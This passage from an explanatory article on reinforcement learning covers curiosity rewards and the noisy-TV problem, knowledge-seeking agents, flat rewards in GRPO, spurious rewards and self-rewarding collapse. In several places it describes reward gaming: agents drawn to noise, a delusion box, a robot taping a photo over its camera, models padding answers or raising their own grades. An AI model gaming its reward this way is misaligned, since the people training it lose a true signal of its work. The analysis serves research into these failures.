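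If the robot is also given a trick coin with the same face on both sides, without being shown which face, its error on the first toss is again 0.25. After that it knows the answer, and the error is 0. A robot rewarded for large errors therefore goes back to the fair coin. Improving its predictor doesn't change this, because even a perfect predictor would have an error of 0.25 on every toss of the fair coin.

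If the reward is surprise in bits, a perfect predictor's average reward equals the *entropy* of the source, a measure of how random it is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a television that picks among 1,024 equally likely channels has 10 bits per press. The agent therefore prefers the most random thing it can find. Burda and colleagues note that a regular pattern has the same effect if it is too complicated for the agent's model or if the agent can see only part of it.

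The agent can still leave a source of noise for something that gives more reward. If the error in a new room starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the first two visits give more reward than a coin toss and the third gives the same. The choice also depends on the agent's other rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, tossing the coin forever is worth 25, more than a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. If the designers multiply the curiosity reward by 0.01, tossing forever is worth only 0.25, and a goal that isn't too far away is worth more.

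Researchers have tried to filter out the noise by choosing better features. In one method, a network learns features by predicting, from the pictures before and after an action, which action the agent took. A television that flickers by itself doesn't help with this prediction, so the features can leave it out. But a picture that changes when the agent presses a remote control reveals that the agent pressed it. This method is therefore vulnerable to televisions that the agent controls, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains.

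Another method, random network distillation, has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network for the current picture. There is a right answer for every picture, so in principle the agent can learn them all, but a noisy television can keep producing pictures the agent hasn't seen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. The television still produced the highest curiosity rewards. Adding a memory, so that the agent earned reward for new kinds of surprise, reduced the distraction but didn't remove it. The version with memory was the only curiosity method tested that did better than an agent with no curiosity reward.

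Newer learners still have this problem. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) points out that the reward from a noisy TV has no cap and doesn't help with the task. Metoyer also describes work by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, who measured how several curiosity rewards change agents' behaviour in gridworlds and found that a correction to the rewards reduced some reward hacking.

### Rewarding progress

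The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991, soon after his first version of curiosity ran into the problem of noise. The agent earns reward when its prediction error falls, rather than when the error is large. The robot then earns nothing from a fair coin, because its error stays at 0.25. It earns 0.25 once from the trick coin, when it finds out which face the coin has.

This reward also runs out. Let eₜ be the agent's expected error after t steps. The reward at step t is eₜ₋₁ − eₜ, so the rewards over T steps add up to e₀ − e_T, because the terms in between cancel. Since an error can't be negative, the total can't exceed e₀. Once everything is either known to the agent or random, no action reduces the error, so every action earns 0.

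The robot's reward is then exhausted, so it has no reason to stay where it is, unlike the robot that earns reward from static. A new piece of furniture would start it exploring again.

Real agents have to estimate their progress from a limited number of predictions, so a run of lucky guesses can look like learning. If the reward counts decreases in error but doesn't subtract increases, the agent could also earn 0.1 repeatedly by letting its error rise from 0.2 to 0.3 and bringing it back down. An agent that could make itself forget could keep earning reward indefinitely by relearning the same things.

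### Rewarding knowledge

Ring and Orseau's *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some future time. Its utility is minus the combined prior probability of the hypotheses that still fit its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent, unlike the prediction-seeker, won't use the delusion box constantly.

With the figures from the prediction-seeker's case, the agent can get more utility from observing the real environment than from overwriting its inputs. If it overwrites its inputs, every hypothesis that includes a box predicts the result equally well. The combined prior of the remaining hypotheses can't fall below 1/8, so the agent's utility can't rise above −1/8. If it observes the real environment, it can eventually reduce the remaining prior to nearly 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, which gives a utility of almost 0. Orseau says in the MIRI interview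 that knowledge can't be faked, because the agent already knows whatever it would put into its own inputs.

The formal statement is weaker, because it covers only an agent that already knows how its environment works and rules out only consistent use of the box. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. However, such an agent would have no reason to clean a floor and might take a sofa apart to see what was inside.

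Orseau (2011) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that a knowledge-seeking agent eventually explores optimally, but he later explained that it works only in deterministic environments. There, the agent always learns something about which hypothesis is true from an input it can't predict. In a random environment, it can mistake noise for information and, as he put it, "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He accepted that this could count as a form of self-delusion.

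Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the definition so that the agent values changes in its beliefs instead of improbable observations. The utility of an observation is how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured as entropy. If the robot already knows that a coin is fair, a toss has 1 bit of surprise but leaves its beliefs unchanged, so it is worth nothing. The first toss of the trick coin also has 1 bit of surprise, but it reveals which face the coin has, so it is worth 1 bit.

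The table gives the robot's average reward under each definition.

| What earns reward | Blank wall | Fair coin, every toss | Trick coin, first toss | Trick coin, later tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fall in expected squared error | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Surprise, in bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gained, in bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

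Orseau and colleagues prove that the new agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it can't escape, such as the one that would suit a prediction-seeker.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared an information-seeking agent with two agents that seek improbable observations. All three explored a small maze in which one square gave a reward with probability 3/4. In one version, the agents knew everything about the maze except where this square was. Once the two surprise-seekers found it, they stayed there, because it was the only source of randomness left. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn once it had located the square, so every action was worth 0 to it, and it wandered at random because its program broke ties randomly.

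In another version, the agents also had to learn the layout. The information-seeker visited about 99% of the maze within 200 steps on average, while the two surprise-seekers visited 87% and 73%. The information-seeker also kept gaining a little information from squares it had already visited, since a square that had never given a reward might still do so. How soon the information gain runs out therefore depends on the hypotheses the agent considers. A single discovery can leave nothing more to learn if the agent considers only a few, but with a longer list the gains shrink and may never quite reach zero.

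Rewarding an agent for information gain doesn't guarantee that it will learn as much as it could. Metoyer describes an environment that Viteri and colleagues built to defeat several exploration rewards, including prediction error and information gain. In that environment, an agent that maximises any one of these rewards acquires information less effectively than it could with another policy.

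## What happens to training when the reward stops carrying information?

Unlike Aslanides and colleagues' information-seeking agent, many trained neural networks never compare returns before they act, so they have no ties to break. They follow a policy, and training slightly adjusts its probabilities after each batch of attempts. A flat reward affects such a network by changing those adjustments.

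### The update and its baseline

The usual training rule is called a *policy gradient*. The network takes an action a, receives a reward r, and the rule changes the network's parameters by

η (r − b) ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely, and η sets the size of the step. The *baseline* b is usually the average reward. The advantage is r − b, so actions that earn more than the average reward become more likely and those that earn less become less likely.

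Suppose the cleaning robot sweeps with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4, and its only parameter is the log odds of sweeping. The gradient of the action's log probability is then +0.4 for sweeping and −0.6 for waiting. If every action earns the same reward, whether 0, 1 or 10, the baseline equals that reward, so the advantage is 0 and the parameter doesn't move.

Without a baseline, a constant reward of 1 would raise the parameter by 0.4η whenever the robot swept and lower it by 0.6η whenever it waited. These changes cancel on average because the robot sweeps 60% of the time and waits 40% of the time. A constant reward has no average effect on any policy, because probabilities always add up to 1 and no change can make every action more likely. The baseline also removes the changes caused by single attempts.

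### What takes over when the values are equal

Designers often add other terms to the reward, and these decide what happens once it is flat. One is an *entropy bonus*, which pays the policy for being random. For a single choice with values Q(a), the policy then maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a),

where τ is the weight of the bonus. Raising π(a) slightly changes this total at a rate of Q(a) − τ log π(a) − τ. At the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would raise the total. It follows that log π(a) equals Q(a)/τ plus a constant, so π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ).

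On the dirty floor, sweeping was worth 0.98 more than waiting. With τ = 0.2, the robot is exp(4.9), or about 134, times as likely to sweep as to wait. On the clean floor the gap is 0 and the robot does either with equal probability. (Over many steps the bonus also counts the randomness of later choices, so the robot would favour places that leave it more options.)

Developers of language models often use a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), and by the same argument the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β). When all the values are equal, this reduces to π_ref(a), so training returns the policy to the reference model. An objective with both terms produces a compromise. If the reference model sweeps 90% of the time and the two terms have equal weight, a flat reward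 leads to sweeping 75% of the time.

With neither term, the policy stays where it is.

| Objective | Best policy | Result when all values are equal | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward plus entropy bonus | proportional to exp(Q/τ) | every action equally likely | returns to uniform |
| Reward minus penalty for leaving the reference | proportional to π_ref exp(Q/β) | the reference model | returns to the reference |
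| Reward alone | any action with the highest Q | no change | stays where the disturbance left it |

The last case holds only approximately in a real network. Many training programs shrink all parameters slightly at each step or carry over momentum from earlier updates. A network also uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an update on one task can change its behaviour on another where the reward is flat.

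Unlike a constant reward, a random reward keeps changing the policy, though not toward any goal. If a coin toss decides each reward, every action has the same expected value, but single attempts still score above or below the baseline. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that in groups of 16 answers with coin-toss rewards, the standardised advantage averages 0 but has a typical size of 0.97. The resulting updates can make the policy either more or less random. In an example with two actions and no limit on the size of updates, random rewards on average make the policy less random if the likelier action has a probability below about 0.82, and more random above that.

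### When all the answers in a group score the same

Flat rewards are common in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0.

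Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. All g answers are right with probability p^g and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^g, so the chance of an uninformative group is

p^g + (1 − p)^g.

The table works this out for groups of eight.

| Chance that an answer is right | All eight wrong | All eight right | Uninformative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | about 0 | 0.85 |
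| 0.05 | 0.66 | about 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | about 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) uses this formula to find the success rate below which most groups are uninformative. It is 0.083 for groups of eight and 0.042 for groups of 16. Doubling the group size only halves the threshold, so using larger groups to help a model that almost always fails takes a lot of compute.

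The formula applies to one prompt at a time. A model that always solves half its prompts and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 0.5, but none of its groups are informative. For any mixture of prompts, the share of uninformative groups is at least as high as the formula gives for the average success rate.

### How often training loses its signal

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of uninformative groups while training six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training used 500 mathematics problems of medium difficulty, with eight answers per group. On average, 28% of groups were uninformative for the largest model and 45% for the smallest. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, 24.8% of groups were uninformative because every answer was wrong, and 15.2% because every answer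 was right.

In a comparison of 245 training set-ups that differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, the share of uninformative groups in the first 100 steps accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Uninformative groups may not have caused all of that variation, because a weak model on hard problems produces many groups in which every answer is wrong, and it would probably finish with low accuracy anyway.

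The share of training steps at which the reward carries no information can grow as training goes on. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, logged a run of 16,882 steps with groups of eight and found no variation in reward at 58.8% of the steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. The run also penalized divergence from the reference model, so only that penalty guided the updates at those steps.

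Aphale and Liu examined how earlier training can make a model prone to this problem. Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu gave versions of a 3-billion-parameter coding model between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same 5,000 problems, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. Before GRPO, the version with the most passes performed best, solving 18.7% of test problems per attempt, compared with 15.1% for the version with one pass. It also had the lowest policy entropy, so its answers varied least.

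GRPO reversed the order. At its peak, the one-pass version solved 80.6% of problems at least once in ten attempts, and the 5.8-pass version solved 48.1%. In one run of the 5.8-pass version, the success rate per attempt fell to 2% by step 200. Aphale and Liu conclude that 85% of its groups carried no gradient at that point, but they calculated this figure from the formula and did not count groups. The calculation uses the success rate on 40 test problems, which may differ from the rate on the training problems.

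The lost gradient helps explain why the model stayed weak, but not why it got worse. At the model's starting success rate of 18.7%, the formula gives only about 19% of groups as uninformative, and an uninformative group doesn't push a policy towards wrong answers. Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to the low entropy itself, along with momentum and parameter shrinkage. The model was also still changing, as the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

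A second coding model, with 6.7 billion parameters, started with success rates between 35% and 41%. The formula implies that at most about 3% of its groups were uninformative. All its versions improved slightly, which fits the theory, although the two models also differ in other ways.

Two simple repairs failed on the overtrained model. A penalty for moving away from the reference model lowered its peak from 52.7% to 46.1%, though Aphale and Liu tried only one strength. If the reference was the overtrained model, as is usual, the penalty would have pulled the policy back towards the model that needed repair. They also tried label smoothing, which raises entropy by spreading some probability over every possible next word. The smoothed model solved 60% of problems per attempt before GRPO, but then peaked at only 21.4% in ten attempts. Extra randomness helps GRPO only if some of it goes to answers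 that could be right.

### Training that starts with no reward at all

A model that never finds a right answer has p = 0, so every group is uninformative. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a puzzle. The model is given a list of links that form a star, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write the path from the centre to a given tip. The 1.5-billion-parameter model they used never solved it.

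The model's success rate stayed at zero with an ordinary group-based method and with three others meant for sparse rewards. On a star graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, it learned to solve the puzzle with all four methods.

One of the methods, VinePPO, scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the success rate of several trial continuations. If no continuation succeeds, every step scores 0, so scoring individual steps adds no information. Another method measures progress with a helper model. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied helpers that could solve 65% or 85% of the puzzles, which gave non-zero scores to at least about half of the steps. Training still failed, and the model often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model being trained,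 so steps that were useful to a helper weren't useful to the model.

The last method is designed to get at least one correct answer per batch, and it penalises failures heavily when failure is almost certain. On a smaller star, these penalties also drove the model to repeat characters. Penalising every answer discourages what the model wrote without directing it towards a right answer.

Adding easier puzzles solved the problem, but only some easy puzzles helped. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large stars too, with the ordinary method and no change to the reward. When the easy puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When their paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list. In both of these cases its average reward levelled off near 0.5, because it solved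 the easy half and none of the hard half. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance which puzzles would teach the right skill.

### What other repairs can recover

Another common remedy is to discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. At p = 0.05 this takes about three groups of eight for every useful one, and at p = 0.99 about 13. At p = 0 it never succeeds, so resampling keeps the updates informative but doesn't help the model learn from prompts it always fails. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models waste a large part of their samples this way, since most of their uniform groups are all wrong.

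He et al. instead add made-up rewards to a uniform group before calculating the advantages. If all eight answers are wrong, one extra reward of 0.1 raises the average above 0 and gives every real answer an advantage of about −0.35. If all eight are right, extra rewards below 1 give every real answer a positive advantage. They compared this with discarding and resampling on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

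| Treatment of uniform groups | Accuracy on the MATH test | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (ordinary GRPO) | 65.0% | 1.0 |
| Discard them | 67.1% | 1.0 |
| Discard and resample | 68.3% | 1.8 |
| Add made-up rewards | 74.1% | 1.0 |

When all eight answers are wrong, the checker gives them the same reward, and GRPO's step of subtracting the group's average removes the information that they were wrong. The made-up rewards restore that information, but they don't show which wrong answer came closest.

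Han and colleagues recover the same information by comparing prompts. They compare each prompt's average reward with those of the other prompts in the batch, and give every answer to that prompt the resulting advantage. This comparison dominates when the final answers to a prompt have low entropy, meaning they mostly agree. When the answers vary, the ordinary comparison within the group dominates. The method therefore helps more when a model keeps making the same mistake than when it makes a different one each time. In the second case, the high entropy favours the ordinary comparison, which still gives an advantage of 0 because all the wrong answers get the same reward.

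When a prompt yields almost no right answers, *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) picks the partial answer with the lowest entropy, meaning the one the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and has the model continue from there in a later batch. The rationale is that sound reasoning tends to have lower entropy than confused reasoning. In a test on 600 partial answers, entropy correlated only weakly with eventual success (−0.23), but it was the best of the measures tried. The method also gives right answers a bonus for being unlike earlier ones, so training can still favour unusual solutions when every answer in a group is right.

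Together the two changes raised a small model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 47.1% to 52.0%. Restarting from partial answers added only 0.9 points by itself. A confident partial answer can make success more likely, but the model still gets no reward for a right answer until it produces one that the checker marks correct.

### Random rewards that improved a model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, although the reasoning above implies they should be useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and decided each reward by coin toss. The model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Changing the probability of a reward, even to one in a thousand, made little difference to the final accuracy. When every reward was 0, the model didn't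 change, as the theory predicts.

The gains mostly didn't appear in other model families, such as Llama and OLMo, which stayed level or got worse. The Qwen model already had an unusual habit of writing Python code to reason about mathematics, though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right about 61% of the time when it wrote code and much less often when it didn't. Training with random rewards made it write code more often, from 65% of answers to as much as 95.6%.

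Random rewards don't favour code, so something else in the training must have favoured it. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule that stops an update from raising a word's probability by more than a fixed proportion, typically 20%. A word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because probabilities stop at 1. Clipping therefore holds back rare words more than common ones, and over many random updates this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

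Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The correction could still matter, because the rest of the update is random and largely cancels over time, while a steady bias adds up. If the correction were one-seventeenth as large and always pointed the same way, its total effect would match that of the rest after about 17², or 289, updates.

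Their experiments are stronger evidence. Models trained without clipping often improved, including a Llama model whose score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before its training broke down. Shao and colleagues had seen no consistent gains without clipping, but they also reported that performance in those runs rose or fell by chance, as we would expect if the updates had no consistent direction.

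Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards damage them less. If n of G answers are right, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G, which shrinks as n approaches G. But this quantity is also the entire signal that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards remove all of it on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

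Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on a newer test, AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) treats the effect as a switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Memorisation probably accounts for part of the Qwen result, but it can't be the whole explanation if random rewards also work on new problems.

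In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of an OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. The main experiment used two versions, one from the end of general training and one from shortly after the start of a phase with more specialised data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

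| Source of the stored answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Because the answers and rewards were identical, the difference between the two versions must come from the models. The run that reached 80% was exceptional, and the researchers could identify it only by testing it against correct answers, so someone with only random rewards wouldn't know which run to keep.

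The prompt also affects the result. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it. They conclude that the prompt brings out behaviour the model has already partly learned, and that random updates sometimes strengthen it. This accounts for both the Qwen results and the failures elsewhere, but not for why the average change was upwards.

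### A wireheaded agent that is still in training

Suppose a robot tapes a photograph over the camera, and training reinforces this trick until the robot earns a reward of 1 in every attempt. The advantage is then 0, so training no longer maintains any of the robot's behaviour, including the wireheading. This is an inference from the update rule, since none of these experiments trained a wireheaded agent.

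If the tape stays on by itself from one attempt to the next, the robot's behaviour can change without affecting its reward. An entropy bonus would make its movements random. A penalty for diverging from a reference model could make it start sweeping again, even with the photograph still over the lens. Without either, it would keep its last habits until something else in training changed them.

If the robot has to put up the photograph in every attempt, it loses reward when it forgets. Suppose it forgets once in a hundred attempts, and training compares attempts in groups of eight. In about 92% of groups, every attempt then earns the same reward. The other 8% contain a lapse, and training on them pushes the robot back towards putting up the photograph. The habit could weaken while lapses were rare, but as they became more common, more groups would contain one and training would correct the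 robot more strongly. Training would therefore preserve the behaviour that protects the robot's reward, but do nothing to maintain the rest.

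## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

A language model's own answers often indicate which answer is right. If a model attempts a problem eight times and gets 12 in five attempts, 12 is more likely to be right than an answer it gave once. Developers can therefore reward the model for giving its most common answer, without knowing the correct one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is appealing because reliable labels are expensive and become harder to obtain as models approach or pass human experts.

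The reward can also come from the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, or from a grade it gives its own answer. Each of these rewards creates a loop, because training changes the model's outputs and the new outputs determine the next reward. A vote or a confidence score favours whatever the model already tends to say, so the model gets more reward by saying it more often. With a self-grade, the model can increase its reward directly by writing a higher grade.

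### How a wrong majority takes over

Suppose 60% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer to a problem and the other 40% give the right one. The most common answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. He and colleagues treat training as a series of rounds, each with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the model as it stood at the start of the round. If the majority answer has probability p, the best policy for that round gives it a probability of

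p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1.44, the odds double each round, from 1.5 to 3, then 6, then 12.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 6 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.07% |

If the right answer had started at 60%, the same steps would have taught the model to give it every time. In a vote of eight samples with ties broken at random, the 40% answer still wins about 29% of the time, so a few lucky votes early in training could reverse the outcome.

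Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove a general version. As training continues, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true. Their proof ignores sampling noise, assumes a small penalty, and treats the probability of each possible answer as separately adjustable. A similar proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes at least some minimum amount of progress. They checked their result on four problems with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answers started with only 7% to 15% of the samples, far from a majority, and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

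The penalty could stop this process if it were always measured against the original model. In the example, the odds of the wrong answer would then double once, and its probability would stay at 75%. But the penalty would have to be strong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a weight of 0.001, which would let the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

### When the loop improves the model

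Reinforcing the most common answer raises accuracy wherever that answer is right. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and its most common answer to the second is wrong. Its average accuracy is 45%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always solve the first problem and never the second, for an average of 50%. If this were all training did, the model's accuracy on those problems could never exceed that of its initial majority vote.

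Real training can exceed that limit, since an update on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on test problems without the answers, its majority vote on those problems became more accurate. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority vote of 32 answers per problem and tested it on problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, the model matched the peak accuracy of a model trained with correct labels, and at its peak it was about twice as accurate as the original model. With the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained with correct labels. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with correct labels kept improving.

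To find out where the gains came from, He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training just raised its confidence in the answer it already preferred.

But training on one problem can help with another. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost all of the model's majority answers were wrong, and rewarding the model for those answers still improved its scores on two mathematics competitions. The model can't have gained by learning the answers it was rewarded for. They attribute the gain to greater confidence, which carries over to other problems, where the model's first preference is more often right. However, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards also improved Qwen models, so some of the gain may come from habits that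 almost any reward would strengthen. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

### What each reward turns into

He and colleagues compared five self-supplied rewards on the same Qwen3 model, tuning the training settings separately for each.

| Reward | How it is calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for the most common final answer, 0 otherwise | Slow decline |
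| Self-certainty | How far the model's predictions for each next word are from treating all words as equally likely | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the words written | Ever shorter answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of the words written | Repetitive padding |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the next-word predictions | Repetitive padding |

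The probability reward favours short answers because each extra word multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-word answer gets about 0.00003. The model therefore gets less reward if it shows its working.

Averaging over the words removes this bias but creates another. Ten words with a probability of 0.5 each have an average log probability of −0.69. Adding 90 words with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.08, even if they add nothing to the answer. Repeated text can raise the average in this way because it is easy to predict.

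Majority voting doesn't reward either trick, because it depends only on the final answer. He and colleagues think self-certainty declines slowly because it puts less pressure on the model than maximising probability directly. But their comparison covered only one pass through the training problems. Even with the most stable settings they found, longer training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that prolonged training on self-certainty ended in overconfident repetition, and that majority voting ended in near-total agreement with almost no correct answers. A related method that also counts votes on rephrased questions drifted towards high uncertainty instead.

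A majority vote counts only final answers, so the reasoning before them can take almost any form after a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random text followed by much the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The model also derived the right formula for a problem about a spinning wheel, then answered 0. All its samples agreed, so it received the full reward both times.

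Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model earns the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every prompt. It would earn the same reward by giving each problem its own fixed answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so the reward doesn't explain why a model would settle on one answer for everything.

### Why every problem can end with the same answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to the parameters that different problems share. The simplest case is one problem with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If the favoured answer has probability p, the average update to its log odds is proportional to

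p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The update is 0 when p is 0.5, largest when p is about 0.79, and 0 again when p is 1. A model trained on a single problem therefore moves towards the answer it already favours and then stops changing.

Suppose half the problems favour "yes", the other half favour "no", and all of them share a parameter that shifts every answer in the same direction. If every favoured answer has a probability of 60%, the two halves update the shared parameter by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it doesn't change. A chance shift towards "yes" might then raise the probability of the favoured answer to 61% in the first half and lower it to 59% in the second. The formula gives updates of 0.052 and 0.044, so the "yes" half now has the larger update and the shift grows. If the favoured answers start at 90%, a shift to 91% and 89% gives updates of 0.067 and 0.076, so the "no" half has the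 larger update and cancels the shift. Shared shifts grow only while the favoured answers have probabilities below about 79%.

The number of problems, N, affects how long they stay undecided. Each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, but the shared parameter receives a signal from every problem. Adding problems slows each one's progress towards certainty without slowing the growth of the shared nudge. Ding estimates that collapse to a single answer requires about

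ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F\*/F))

problems. Here δ is the size of the initial nudge, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, F is the update at the starting confidence and F\* is the largest possible update. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1, the number of problems at which half the runs collapsed rose steeply with starting confidence.

| Starting probability of each favoured answer | Problems at which half the runs collapsed |
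|---|---|
| 54% | 189 |
| 62% | 536 |
| 75% | 8,740 |
| Above 79% | No collapse at any size tested |

He et al. had seen a similar pattern in a language model. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. Each step used 32 problems, so the model practised each problem 600 times in the smallest set but only about 38 times in the set of 512. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, and found that the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. This is compatible with Ding's theory, which adds a reason for different problems to converge on the same answer.

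Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network saw six digits and had to decide whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. It trained briefly on labelled examples, then on its own majority votes. To remove the shared direction, Ding ran the network on each input and on a copy with the two halves swapped, then subtracted one output from the other, which cancels any general bias towards one answer.

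None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding restored a strong shared bias. Restoring the bias is the more informative test because the design guarantees part of the first result. Swapping the halves always reverses the network's answer, so the network can't give the same answer to every possible input. In an ordinary network, a collapse reduced accuracy from 82% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

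The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions based on the starting network were right in 71% of cases, whereas predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. One network started with almost no undecided problems, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the link to He and colleagues' results is a plausible inference.

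A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems prevented the network from collapsing to a single answer. But the network learned another rule that had nothing to do with the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

### Models that grade their own work

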